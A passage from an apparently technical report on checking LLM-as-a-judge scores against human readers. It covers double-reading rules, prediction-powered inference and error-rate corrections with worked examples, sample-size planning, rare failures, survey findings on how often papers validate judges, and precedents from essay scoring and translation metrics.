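A second reader doubles the reading work, and the benefit depends on how the evaluator combines the two verdicts. *Tiny Moves* counts an error only if both readers flag it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) takes the lower of two scores, so one reader's objection is enough to mark an output down. Both papers call their rule conservative, but the first rule counts fewer errors than a single reader would, and the second counts more. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are bad, and each reader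 independently flags 70% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. Requiring both flags would catch about 10 bad outputs and wrongly flag about 1 good one, while accepting either flag would catch about 18 and wrongly flag about 15.

| Rule for calling an output bad | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs flagged | Reported share of bad outputs | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader flags it | 14 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 22% | 100 |
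| Both readers flag it | 10 of 20 | 1 of 80 | 11% | 200 |
| Either reader flags it | 18 of 20 | 15 of 80 | 33% | 200 |
| A third reader settles disputes | 16 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 18% | about 223 |

The single reader's 22% is close to the true figure only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. A third reader makes each verdict more trustworthy, except when all the readers make the same mistake. This adds little work, since the first two readers agree on most outputs.

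hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a practitioner's guide, recommends relying on one principal expert instead, who gives each output a pass or a fail and writes down why. That keeps the standard consistent and makes the reasons available to others, but one reader's mistakes then go unnoticed. A cheaper compromise than double reading is to give a second expert part of the sample. In the study of how models respond to contradiction, the second expert labelled 100 of the 320 responses, which added less than a third to the reading.

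Evaluators can also mix in outputs whose quality they already know. METR did this with human changes that had previously been merged, and its maintainers accepted only 68% of them. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) used pairs of database records with known answers. Its two readers gave matching pairs an average score of 9.8 and non-matching pairs an average of 1.9, so they could clearly do the task.

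Known items take time to prepare and read, and a handful isn't enough to estimate a reader's miss rate precisely. If a reader misses 6 of 20 planted bad outputs, the true miss rate could be from about 15% to 50%. The planted errors also need to be as plausible as the system's own, and some should come late in the session, where they can reveal fatigue.

Checking facts protects best against persuasion, because a well-written argument can't change a figure in a source document. A reader can run all of a program's tests instead of two or three simple ones, or open the contract to confirm the $43.2 million. hamel.dev advises putting background information and lookup tools on the same screen as the output so that readers use them. But checking is slow, and many qualities have no fact to check. It may only become clear whether a memo's advice on a liability clause was sound if the vendor and the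 customer end up in a dispute, and until then the evaluator has to rely on a lawyer's opinion.

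## How many outputs to read, which ones, and how to correct the score

Evaluators can usually read only a small share of a system's outputs carefully. If they pick that share at random, they can use it to correct the judge's average score and to work out how far off the corrected figure might be. The corrected figure estimates the average verdict their readers would have given to all the outputs, so it still includes any mistake the readers share.

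### Subtracting the gap found in a random sample

For any set of outputs,

readers' average = judge's average − average of (judge − reader)

The last term is the gap, so the equation holds by definition. Evaluators know the judge's average, because the judge scores every output. They don't know the gap, but they can estimate it from the outputs that people have read:

**estimated average = judge's average on all outputs − average of (judge − reader) on the sample**

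This is *prediction-powered inference* for an average. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published the general method in 2023. Like Kim's design, described earlier, it relies on people reading a random sample of outputs, so a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 2,000 outputs, and people read a random 100 of them without seeing the judge's verdicts.

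| | Readers accept | Readers reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| Judge fails | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

In the sample, the judge passes 78% of outputs and the readers accept 62%, a gap of 16 points. Subtracting that gap from the judge's 80% pass rate on the full set gives a corrected pass rate of 64%.

Two things make this figure uncertain. The 2,000 outputs are themselves only a sample of what the system might produce, and the 100 readings are a much smaller sample. Chen and colleagues, in their work on noisy judges, give the variance as the sum of two terms, which in words are

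variance = (variance of the judge's scores) / (number judged) + (variance of judge − reader) / (number read)

The first term is 0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000, or 0.00008. The second term uses the judge's score minus the readers' score, which is +1 for the 18 outputs that only the judge accepted, −1 for the 2 that only the readers accepted, and 0 for the other 80. The variance of these differences is 0.20 − 0.16² = 0.174, and dividing by 100 gives 0.00174. The square root of the sum of the two terms is 0.043, so a 95% interval extends about 8 points either way. The readings alone give 62%, plus or minus about 10 points.

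Two thousand judge verdicts have therefore narrowed the margin only from 9.5 points to 8.4, and another 29 readings would have done the same. The judge adds so little because it disagrees with the readers on a fifth of the outputs. The difference between judge and reader has a variance of 0.174, compared with 0.236 for the readers' verdicts, so estimating it equally precisely takes about three-quarters as many readings. Having the judge score more outputs would barely help, since even an unlimited number would leave a margin of 8.2 points. A judge that disagreed with the readers on only 5 outputs in 100 would bring the margin below 5 points.

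A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's scores less weight when they predict the readers' verdicts poorly. For pass/fail verdicts, the calculation is short. The readers accepted 60 of the 78 outputs that the judge passed (77%) and 2 of the 22 that it failed (9%). The judge passed 80% of all 2,000 outputs, so the corrected pass rate is 80% × 77% + 20% × 9%, or about 63%, with a margin of 7.8 points. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with 2,000 outputs and 20 to 200 readings, PPI++ typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than the plain version. The simulated judges were weak, with each error rate between 20% and 40%, and discounting the scores helps more when the judge is weaker.

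When a judge gives graded scores, its step from 2 to 3 may correspond to a much smaller difference for the readers than its step from 4 to 5. Chen and colleagues simulated such a case with a three-point scale. All the corrections remained valid, but the shortest intervals came from estimating the readers' average separately for each judge score instead of fitting a straight line.

### Correcting from the judge's error rates

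The other common correction starts from the formula for the judge's pass rate given at the beginning of this report and solves it for the true pass rate:

**true pass rate = (judge's pass rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)**

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to judges. In the example, the judge passed 18 of the 38 outputs that the readers rejected, a false-pass rate of 47%, and failed 2 of the 62 that they accepted, a false-fail rate of 3%. The corrected pass rate is (0.80 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47 − 0.03), or about 66%. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of error of about 13 points, which is wider than with no judge.

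| Method | Estimated pass rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 80% | 1.8 points |
| Readings alone | 62% | 9.5 points |
| Judge's average minus the gap in the sample | 64% | 8.4 points |
| The same, tuned | 63% | 7.8 points |
| Correction from error rates | 66% | 12.9 points |

The uncorrected score has by far the smallest margin of error but is the furthest from the truth, because the margin covers only chance, not the judge's mistakes.

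The last three rows use the same data but adjust the score by different amounts. The judge passed 80% of all outputs but 78% of the sample, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than the rest. Each method can be rewritten as the readers' 62% plus a multiple of that 2-point difference. The plain method adds all of it, the tuned version adds about two thirds, and the error-rate correction divides it by 0.49, which roughly doubles it. Much of the difference is due to chance in which outputs were sampled, so the error-rate correction also roughly doubles that chance error.

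Chen and colleagues prove that, for large random samples, the error-rate correction always has at least as much variance as even the plain method, and that the two are equal only if the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the votes (between 41 and 49 per pair of models) as the readings. The tuned method's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. The error-rate correction's were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them almost useless to an evaluator. But by the usual formula, the same votes without any judge would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges predicted these votes too poorly for any correction to benefit much from their judgments.

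Lee and colleagues worked out when the error-rate correction improves on using the human readings alone. If the judge's two error rates are equal and it has scored an unlimited number of outputs, the correction helps only when the judge is right more than about 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where half the outputs are good. At 90% accuracy, it helps if the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition for the correction to help, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

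The error-rate correction can stay accurate when output quality changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same, as the experiment by Landesberg and Narayan showed. Suppose a judge passes 30% of bad outputs and fails 10% of good ones, and half of a system's outputs are good. The judge passes 60% of them. The evaluator has only an old set of readings, in which a quarter of the outputs were good and the judge passed 45%, a gap of 20 points. Subtracting that gap from the new score gives 40%, which is 10 points too low. The error-rate correction gives the right answer, (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%.

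This also lets evaluators decide how many good and bad outputs the labelled set should contain. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each as a pilot and then using

number of bad outputs / number of good outputs ≈ (1 / judge's pass rate − 1) × √(false-pass rate / false-fail rate)

For the judge in the worked example, the ratio is about 0.96, so the set should be nearly half bad outputs, whereas the random sample had 38 bad and 62 good. But nobody knows which outputs are bad before reading them, so the advice is mainly useful to a team that already has labelled outputs to choose from.

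The error rates may also differ between systems, and the correction then magnifies the difference. This explains the case reported earlier, in which Fiedler corrected two models' biology scores with shared error rates and made a reversed ranking worse. The correction divides by one minus the sum of the two error rates. With one judge, that number was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The interval around 0.09 included 0, the value for a judge that is guessing. With the second judge, the values were 0.18 and 0.53. For mathematics questions, the second judge's values were 0.64 and 0.67, close enough that sharing error rates would do little harm.

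Fiedler recommends estimating this number separately for each system before sharing error rates between them, and warns that finding no clear difference is necessary but not sufficient to justify sharing them. This check requires people to read outputs from every system, which removes much of the saving. An evaluator who has those readings might as well use the tuned method on each system. The error-rate correction is for evaluators who can't get a fresh random sample and have good reason to think the judge's error rates haven't changed.

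### How many readings a judge can save

Kim turns the same reasoning into a sample-size calculation. Let n\* be the number of readings that would give the desired precision without a judge, N the number of outputs the judge scores, and ρ the correlation between the judge's scores and the readers'. Her variance formula can be rearranged to give

readings needed = N / (1 + (N / n\* − 1) / (1 − ρ²))

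As N grows, the required number of readings falls toward a floor of **n\* × (1 − ρ²)**. The judge accounts for a share ρ² of the variation in the readers' scores, and people have to estimate the rest by reading. With n\* = 200 and ρ² = 0.7, the floor is 60 readings. The requirement is about 65 if the judge scores 2,000 outputs and about 92 if it scores 400.

In the worked example, ρ² is 0.34. The table shows how many readings an evaluator would need for various margins in that example, with 2,000 judged outputs and a true pass rate near 62%.

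| Desired margin | No judge | The judge in the example (ρ² = 0.34) | A better judge (ρ² = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 91 | 61 | 28 |
| 5 points | 362 | 256 | 124 |
| 3 points | 1,006 | 804 | 466 |

Halving the margin of error means reading roughly four times as many outputs, with or without a judge. The saving from using a judge shrinks for very small margins, because the number of outputs read is then no longer small compared with the 2,000 judged.

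Comparing two systems requires reading more outputs than scoring one. If each system's score has a margin of 8.4 points and the readings are independent, the difference between the scores has a margin of about 12 points, so an apparent lead of 10 points could be due to chance. Reading both systems' outputs for the same tasks usually reduces this margin, because differences in task difficulty largely cancel out.

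An evaluator has to guess ρ² before reading anything, and guessing too high makes the result less precise than planned. Someone who expects 0.7 and collects 65 readings will get the precision of about 106 readings instead of 200 if the true value is 0.4. Kim warns that a small pilot may overestimate ρ². With 30 outputs and roughly bell-shaped scores, a true ρ² of 0.4 can appear as anything from about 0.1 to 0.65. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value or repeating the calculation over a plausible range.

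Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula that works in the other direction, from the readings an evaluator has to the number they are worth:

effective readings = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n / N))

The 100 readings in the example are worth about 147. Arawjo concludes from simulations that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least about 0.4, but not when it is below 0.2. At 0.4, the readings count for about 1.5 times their number. For pass/fail verdicts, the two thresholds correspond to kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43. They are rules of thumb, since the benefit depends on how much effort a reading takes. At a ρ² of 0.4, 30 readings and 300 judged outputs are worth 47 readings, and a team that can get 17 more readings in an afternoon doesn't need a judge for that gain.

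Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimated what share of a shopping site's top four search results were relevant. Thirty queries with human labels gave a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 more queries reduced it to 3.50 and cost $946. The smaller Claude 3 Haiku reduced it to 3.86 for $79. Since the standard error falls with the square root of the number of labelled queries, Sonnet's verdicts reduced it about as much as 19 more human-labelled queries would have, and Haiku's about as much as 10.

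Most of that money was wasted, because the precision hardly improved after the model had judged 3,000 queries, which is 100 for each query that people had labelled. At the same price per query, judging 3,000 with Sonnet would have cost about $47.

Divekar also used the method to rank three versions of a live search system, from 8,400 judge verdicts and 100 human labels that took experts two hours. The judge's raw scores couldn't separate the versions. A later test on customers confirmed the method's ranking, and the winning version raised daily sales by about 4%. One correct ranking is weak evidence, though, since a random guess would be right one time in six.

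### Which outputs to read

All these margins apply only if the outputs people read were chosen purely at random. Someone should list all the outputs, have a computer pick from the list at random, and read every output it picks, including the long and tedious ones. The first hundred outputs in a log, or a hundred that a colleague thought were typical, may have a different gap from the rest, and there is no formula for checking whether they do.

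The sample should also not be used to develop the judge, or it will understate the gap. Arawjo says that even looking at the sample informally and then making a small change to the prompt breaks this rule, and recommends setting aside separate outputs for tuning.

A random sample doesn't have to give every output the same chance of being read. An evaluator can also sample at random from separate groups of outputs, which is called *stratified sampling*. In the example, the judge passed 1,600 outputs and failed 400, so the evaluator could draw 80 readings at random from the passes and 20 from the failures to match that mix. The plain average of the readers' verdicts then needs no further correction, and its margin is about 7.8 points, the same as for the tuned method.

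Evaluators may also read more from one group than its size warrants, as long as they reweight the results. Suppose they read 50 outputs the judge passed and 50 it failed, and the readers accept 38 of the passes and 5 of the failures. The plain average of 43% is far too low, because failures make up half the sample but only a fifth of all outputs. Weighting each group by its real size gives 80% × 76% + 20% × 10%, or about 63%. The margin is 9.6 points, so with this split the judge's grades do nothing to narrow it. The split would still make sense for someone who mainly wants to know how much good work the judge rejects.

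For estimating an average, extra readings help most where the judge predicts the readers' scores poorly. Kim gives an example with two kinds of output, 500 of each, where ρ² is 0.8 for the first kind and 0.3 for the second. To match the precision of 200 readings without a judge, the best plan is to read 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, 94 in all. A plan that reads 150 of the first and 45 of the second takes 195 readings to reach the same precision.

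Careful allocation helps less than that contrast suggests. By Kim's formula, reading both kinds at the same rate takes about 101 readings, 7 more than the best plan. Across the cases she compares, the best allocation saves at most 12.9% over a uniform rate, and just over 2% when the two values of ρ² are 0.6 and 0.3. A uniform random sample is therefore a sensible default, and the main mistake to avoid is concentrating the readings on outputs that the judge already handles well.

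The formulas above don't allow for choosing what to read next based on the readings so far. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on these corrections assumes a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results. Newer methods do allow such adaptive choices.

Reading outputs that look suspicious, because two judges disagree about them, a scanner flags them or a user complains, may well reveal faults that a random sample of 100 would miss. But nobody knows how likely an ordinary output was to enter such a collection, so evaluators can't reweight it. If people read 40 flagged outputs and found 30 of them bad, adding these to the random sample in the example would lower the readers' acceptance rate from 62% to 51%, even though the system hadn't changed. Evaluators should keep the two collections apart and use the flagged one only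 to find out what goes wrong and why.

Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, argue against choosing outputs purely at random when the aim is to estimate how well a judge agrees with people, rather than the average score. Their method draws 20 random subsets and calculates how well the judge agrees with several other models on each. People then read the subset where this agreement is closest to the agreement over all outputs. Compared with a single random subset, the method reduced the average error by 18.7% and needed 32.5% fewer readings for the same accuracy. In return for the smaller typical error, they accept an estimate that is no longer guaranteed to be right on average. The method also assumes that a subset typical of how judges agree with each other is typical of how they agree with people. That is doubtful for outputs that mislead all the judges in the same way,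 like the wrong mathematics answers in Zhou's experiment.

### Rare failures

An average pass rate can be precise enough for most purposes and still provide little information about rare but serious failures. Suppose people read 60 random outputs and none contains an invented legal citation. If 5% of all outputs had one, the chance of drawing 60 without any would be 0.95^60, or 4.6%. A rate near 5% is therefore still just compatible with the result, and at that rate 2,000 outputs would contain about 100 such failures.

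If a reader finds no failures in n outputs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 outputs without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

A judge or scanner can help find rare failures, but it is less useful for showing that failures are rare. Suppose a scanner flags 40 of 2,000 outputs, and people read all 40 and confirm 15 failures. The system's failure rate is then at least 0.75%. If people also read 60 of the 1,960 unflagged outputs and find no failures, there could still be about 95 that the scanner missed, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.75% to about 5.5%. Lowering the upper figure would require reading more unflagged outputs or having independent evidence that the scanner rarely misses failures.

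### Very small samples

Arawjo's paper introduces evalstats, an open-source program that applies these corrections to a spreadsheet of results. The program reports no statistics if people have read fewer than 15 outputs per system or condition, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. The limit of 15 is partly a judgement call. Arawjo bases it loosely on simulations, in which reliable tests were hardest to achieve at that size, and on an earlier finding that prediction-powered inference can do worse than the human readings alone when there are very few of them.

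Perfect agreement in a small sample can make the margin of error too small. Suppose people read 30 outputs and agree with the judge on all of them. The estimated gap and its estimated variance are both zero, so the formula gives a margin of only 1.8 points for a judge that passes 80% of 2,000 outputs. But by the rule for rare failures, the judge could still be wrong about nearly 10% of outputs. The program doesn't yet guard against this. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary readings to the sample, one in which the judge wrongly passed an output and one in which it wrongly failed one. The estimated gap stays at zero, but the margin becomes about 9 points, which is more realistic for 30 readings.

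The choice of method also matters more with small samples. Many researchers calculate confidence intervals by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing thousands of new samples from the original one and measuring how much the result varies. In Arawjo's simulations, most bootstrap intervals were too narrow with fewer than 100 items. For paired pass/fail results, none of the bootstrap methods was reliable even at 100. The paper recommends standard intervals instead, such as Wilson's for a single pass rate.

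Some researchers use a small sample only to show that the judge agrees well with people, and then run their statistical tests on the judge's raw scores. Arawjo shows how this can mislead, using 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters had scored all the essays, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). A panel of six language models also scored the essays. On a random sample of 30 per topic, the panel's average agreed with the raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66, which many researchers would accept as validation. Yet the panel's raw scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because the panel overrated the essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale.

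After correction with the same 120 readings, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the exercise with 300 different random samples, the corrected test showed a significant difference in 5% of them, the false-alarm rate such a test is designed to have.

Higher agreement doesn't necessarily make the raw scores safer. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, false alarms were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range usually called almost perfect. This is probably because a judge with little random error produces precise averages, so even a slight bias toward one system or topic becomes statistically significant. A correction based on random readings removes that bias on average, and its margin of error shows how much might remain.

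## How often evaluators read outputs, and what they do when scores mislead

Corrections like these need a random set of human readings, and most papers that use a judge don't report any comparison with people. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on natural language generation (NLG), which includes summarising, translation and conversation. They had language models extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four conferences between 2020 and 2025, then analysed the 3,334 papers on the 30 most common generation tasks. Fewer than 1% of those published before 2023 used a judge. In 2025, 46% did, while the share with human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%.

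Nearly two thirds of the papers that used a model as a judge reported no comparison with people. Over the six years, 679 papers used a judge, and 254 of them (37%) reported a comparison. The rate was similar in 2025, when 46% of all papers used a judge and 16% checked it against people, which is about 35% of those that used one.

Of the 433 papers that used both a model judge and human evaluation, 179 didn't compare the two. Many could easily have done so, since about three quarters of the 179 had used both to rate at least one of the same qualities.

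Model judges don't seem to have replaced human evaluators within individual papers. Yang and colleagues found that papers using a model judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to report human evaluation, after adjusting for year, task and conference. With the same adjustments, the decline in human evaluation by 2025 is barely statistically significant.

In papers that reported a comparison between model judges and people, agreement depended on what was being rated. In 70 papers that people examined in detail, the median correlation was moderately high for overall quality but about 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence, with wide variation. Judges also agreed poorly with people on whether a text was useful for its task. The correlation for fluency may be low partly because current models write so fluently that the ratings vary little. The reported correlations may also be too high overall,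 since researchers have a reason to leave out results when their judge did badly.

Yang and colleagues had people extract these correlations because a check showed that the models had missed most of them. The models found an average of 4.3 results per paper, compared with 13.9 for people, mainly because converting the papers to plain text had destroyed the tables. Results for overall quality often appear in the running text, so they survived the conversion. They made up 26% of the results the models extracted but only 6% of those people extracted. Without the human check, the survey would have given far too much weight to overall quality, on which judges do well.

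Even in medicine, where a wrong score can lead to harm, studies often use few human evaluators. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, reviewed 49 studies and found a median of two human evaluators. Thirteen studies had none, and the median among the other 36 was three. These numbers don't show how many outputs the evaluators read, so a study with two evaluators could still have checked hundreds.

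Nearly three quarters of the 49 studies did not test the judge for any bias. Three tested whether the order of answers affected the judge, two tested for self-preference, and one tested for a preference for longer answers. None checked whether the judge's scores stayed stable over time, so a hospital that adopted one of these judges would have no evidence of how long its validation would last.

### Human checking in companies

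Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 AI agents in production or pilot use. Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation methods. Of these, 74% said people check the outputs, 52% used a model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules.

Of the respondents, 74% use human evaluation. They could choose several methods, so this figure doesn't show that they "depend primarily on human evaluation", as stated in the paper's abstract. With 31 answers, the true share could be from about 57% to 86%, and the respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks. Still, about 12 of the 16 respondents who used a model as a judge also had people checking, which suggests few of these companies rely on a judge alone.

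In much of this checking, an employee approves the agent's proposed action before it is carried out. This protects the customer, but it tests the judge only if someone compares the employee's decision with the judge's verdict. Two of the interviewed teams used a better method, in which the judge gave each output a confidence score and experts read the low-confidence outputs plus a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample was needed to find outputs where the judge was confident but wrong.

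Practitioners seem to trust their own reading more than automatic scores. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) cites an earlier study, based on 18 interviews and 61 survey responses, in which 71% preferred manual inspection to automated measures.

### Reading on a schedule

Anthropic advises teams to read a sample of transcripts every week and deal with user feedback constantly. It recommends larger studies, in which trained raters grade outputs systematically, only for calibrating model judges and for subjective work. Once a team has calibrated its judge closely against experts, Anthropic considers occasional human review sufficient.

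*AI Evals*, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar's guide based on their courses for engineers and product managers, recommends that one person who knows the users spend half an hour reading 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change. For a product in use, they suggest reading at least 100 new transcripts every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 in each of the weeks between. A new system needs a full review every week until its patterns of failure stabilize, while a mature one may need it only monthly.

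These numbers come from experience, not experiments, and they suit short outputs best. Reading 20 to 50 outputs in half an hour leaves 36 to 90 seconds for each. That may be enough for a customer-service reply, but the readers studied by Wen and colleagues were often misled even with three minutes per question.

A reading of this size can reveal an obvious new fault but can't measure the gap precisely. For the judge in the previous section's worked example, whose gap was 16 points, 20 random readings would estimate the gap to within about 18 points, and 50 would estimate it to within about 12. The 10 to 20 transcripts read each week are even less suitable, because Husain and Shankar recommend choosing unusual ones, such as very long conversations or those flagged by an automatic monitor. They also advise including some random transcripts in every batch, and only those can be used to estimate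 the gap.

### Events that call for a new sample

A team that reads outputs on a fixed schedule can still rely on old readings that no longer apply. Suppose a team reads 25 random outputs a week and pools four weeks to estimate how far the model-graded score exceeds its own. After the third week, it switches to a new model whose mistakes are more plausible, and the gap rises from 5 points to 25. The pooled estimate is (75 × 5 + 25 × 25) / 100 = 10 points, so the team will subtract 10 points from the new model's score when it should subtract 25.

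Teams therefore also need to read when something changes. What they need to read depends on the change.

| Event | What may be different | What people need to read |
|---|---|---|
| A new system or model version | The kinds of mistakes it makes | A random sample of its outputs |
| A new prompt or new tools for the system | The outputs | A random sample of the new outputs |
| A new judge, or new instructions for the old one | The judge's error rates | Often nothing new: the judge can score outputs that people have already read |
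| New users or new kinds of task | The mix of requests | Outputs for the new requests |
| A round of optimisation | How convincing the remaining mistakes are | A random sample of the optimised outputs |

Changing the judge takes the least work to recheck, because the human verdicts on the old outputs still apply. The team can score those outputs with the new judge and recalculate the gap between its scores and the human verdicts in minutes. This works only if nobody used those verdicts to choose the new judge or write its instructions.

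The same method can detect changes to the judge that the team doesn't know about. A company that offers a model over the internet may update it without changing the model's name. If a team keeps a fixed set of outputs that people have read and has the judge score them every week, a shift in those scores will reveal the update without anyone rereading the outputs. It won't reveal a change in the system being judged, because the fixed set contains none of that system's new outputs.

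New users can change how accurate a judge's scores are, even when the software stays the same, because they may word their requests differently. The judge in SciIntBench, for example, was much less accurate on requests that only hinted at their goal.

Optimisation is the clearest reason to read a new sample, because Zhou's experiment showed that it can make earlier readings useless for correcting the score. It is also the change a team is most likely to overlook, since the rising score looks like good news.

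Husain and Shankar also advise reading outputs after incidents, when complaints rise, and when a score changes without explanation. Complaints can come late, however. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues builds an agent for insurance approvals, where mistakes become visible only through financial losses or delays for patients. Evaluators can notice an implausible score sooner. If a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, Anthropic considers the task itself probably faulty. Wahi similarly treats a perfect score as a warning.

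### Whether regular reading scales

Anthropic recommends manual review but also lists the objections to it: reading takes time and "doesn't scale", coverage is inconsistent, and reviewers get tired. If a product goes from a thousand outputs a day to a million, a team can't read a thousand times as many.

The number of outputs people read doesn't have to grow with the number the system produces, because the precision of an estimate depends mainly on the first number and hardly at all on the second. A random sample of 100 gives almost the same margin of error for two million outputs as for two thousand. Growth in output is therefore no reason to stop reading, and people need to read a smaller share of the outputs as the product grows.

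Even when evaluators read only a sample, the work grows with the time each output takes to read and the number of systems being scored. At its least demanding, Husain and Shankar's schedule involves reading 100 transcripts every four weeks and 10 in each of the other weeks, or about 1,690 a year. At a minute each, that takes 28 hours. At half an hour each, which would be quick for a due diligence memo, it takes an expert 845 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. Each system also needs its own readings, because readings of one system's outputs can't safely be used to correct another's score. A team that compares ten versions and reads 100 outputs from each must read 1,000 outputs, however few its customers receive.

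The objection is therefore mostly right about long expert work and frequent new versions, but mostly wrong about volume. A team that can't read a proper sample from every version can use the judge to reject the clearly worse ones and read outputs only from those it might release. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) similarly recommends judge scores for sorting cases and for catching changes that break something, but treats them as validation only when people have also reviewed a sample. People should also occasionally read some of the rejected work, because the judge may reject a good version.

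How many outputs to read also depends on how much harm a wrong score could do. Kim accepts that judge ratings may replace human ones where the quality being rated is well defined and errors have limited consequences, but not in areas such as safety assessment or mental health. A team might reasonably read 20 outputs a month from a tool that suggests titles for meeting notes and several hundred from one that advises patients.

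### Essay scoring: limits set in advance

Testing companies faced the same problem with software that scores essays, and some set limits on how far its scores could differ from human scores before they used it. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) describes the limits at ETS, which runs the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school. The software's agreement with human raters, measured by weighted kappa, should be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters. Its average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average, or within 0.10 for subgroups of candidates, such as speakers of a particular first language.

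The judge in the previous section's worked example would fail both main tests. Its kappa with the readers is 0.54, and its gap was 16 percentage points, above the limit of 0.15 standard deviations, which is about 7 points here. Even a judge that met both limits might be unsuitable for a leaderboard, where systems are often less than 7 points apart.

ETS decided to use its program, e-rater, to check human scores on GRE essays. Chaitanya Ramineni and colleagues (2012) report in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* that a person scores every essay on a six-point scale, and a second person reads it if e-rater's score differs by more than half a point. This rule catches many careless human scores, as well as essays that confuse the software. It can't catch an essay that misleads both the first reader and e-rater, and it saves only the second reading.

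Texas has gone further with its state school tests. The *Texas Tribune* reported in 2024 that a program would score the written answers first and that people would rescore about a quarter of them, including answers the program scored with low confidence, answers of a kind it didn't recognise, and a random sample. Pan and colleagues found nearly the same arrangement in two companies. Here too, only the random sample shows how accurate the program is on ordinary answers.

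Few users of language-model judges state in advance how large a gap would make them stop using a score. Doing so would be easy, and it would keep a team from deciding that a gap is acceptable after seeing which system benefits from it. The essay programs had an easier task, though, because a testing company knows its questions and roughly who will sit the exam, while a model developer may change the system being judged every few weeks.

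### Translation metrics: a new test every year

Machine translation researchers have repeatedly tested their automatic metrics against human assessments for well over a decade. Each year, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collects new translations from current systems and has people assess them. Developers run their metrics on the same translations, and the organisers compare the metrics' scores with the human assessments for whole systems and for single passages.

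Because the translations are new, tuning a metric on earlier human ratings isn't enough for it to do well. The yearly test also shows whether a metric still works as the systems improve. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Nitika Mathur, Timothy Baldwin and Trevor Cohn (2020) found that a few unusually bad systems could make a metric's correlation with human ratings look much higher than it was among the good systems. An evaluator who validates a judge on a mix of strong and very weak systems can likewise overestimate how well it agrees with people about the strong ones.

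These tests have repeatedly shown the weakness of BLEU, a 2002 measure that counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation. The organisers' report on the 2022 round even had "Stop Using BLEU" in its title. According to Yang and colleagues, the share of translation papers using BLEU fell from 88.6% in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025, while COMET, a newer metric trained on human ratings, reached 39%. Some researchers presumably keep BLEU for the legitimate reason that it lets readers compare new results with old ones. Even so, annual retesting hasn't been enough to make the field drop BLEU quickly.

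The shared test also lets teams skip their own validation, but a metric that did well on it may still be wrong about a new system's particular mistakes. Only 26% of the translation papers in the survey included any human evaluation. Results from the 2025 round, which Yang and colleagues cite in their recommendations, support using language-model judges to compare whole translation systems, but the judges were weaker on individual passages.

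### Repairs, corrected scores and hidden checks

When human readers find that scores misrepresent the outputs, the right response depends on the cause. If the grader applied a sound criterion wrongly, the evaluator can fix the grader, as the CORE-Bench team did when its grader rejected rounded numbers. Evaluators who kept the old outputs can then rescore every system with the fixed grader and publish consistent results. If they didn't keep them, the old and new scores shouldn't be compared directly. Husain and Shankar accept this loss of comparability as a normal result of improving a test, and suggest tracking long-term progress with measures such as how many customers leave.

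When readers object to something the rubric doesn't mention, someone has to rewrite the rubric. Husain and Shankar say the most common mistake is to ask one judge to catch too many kinds of error, and they recommend a separate judge for each. If an assistant sometimes fails to pass customers to a human, for example, one judge would check only for that failure. Anthropic also recommends using a separate judge for each quality and letting it answer "Unknown" when information is missing, so that it doesn't have to guess.

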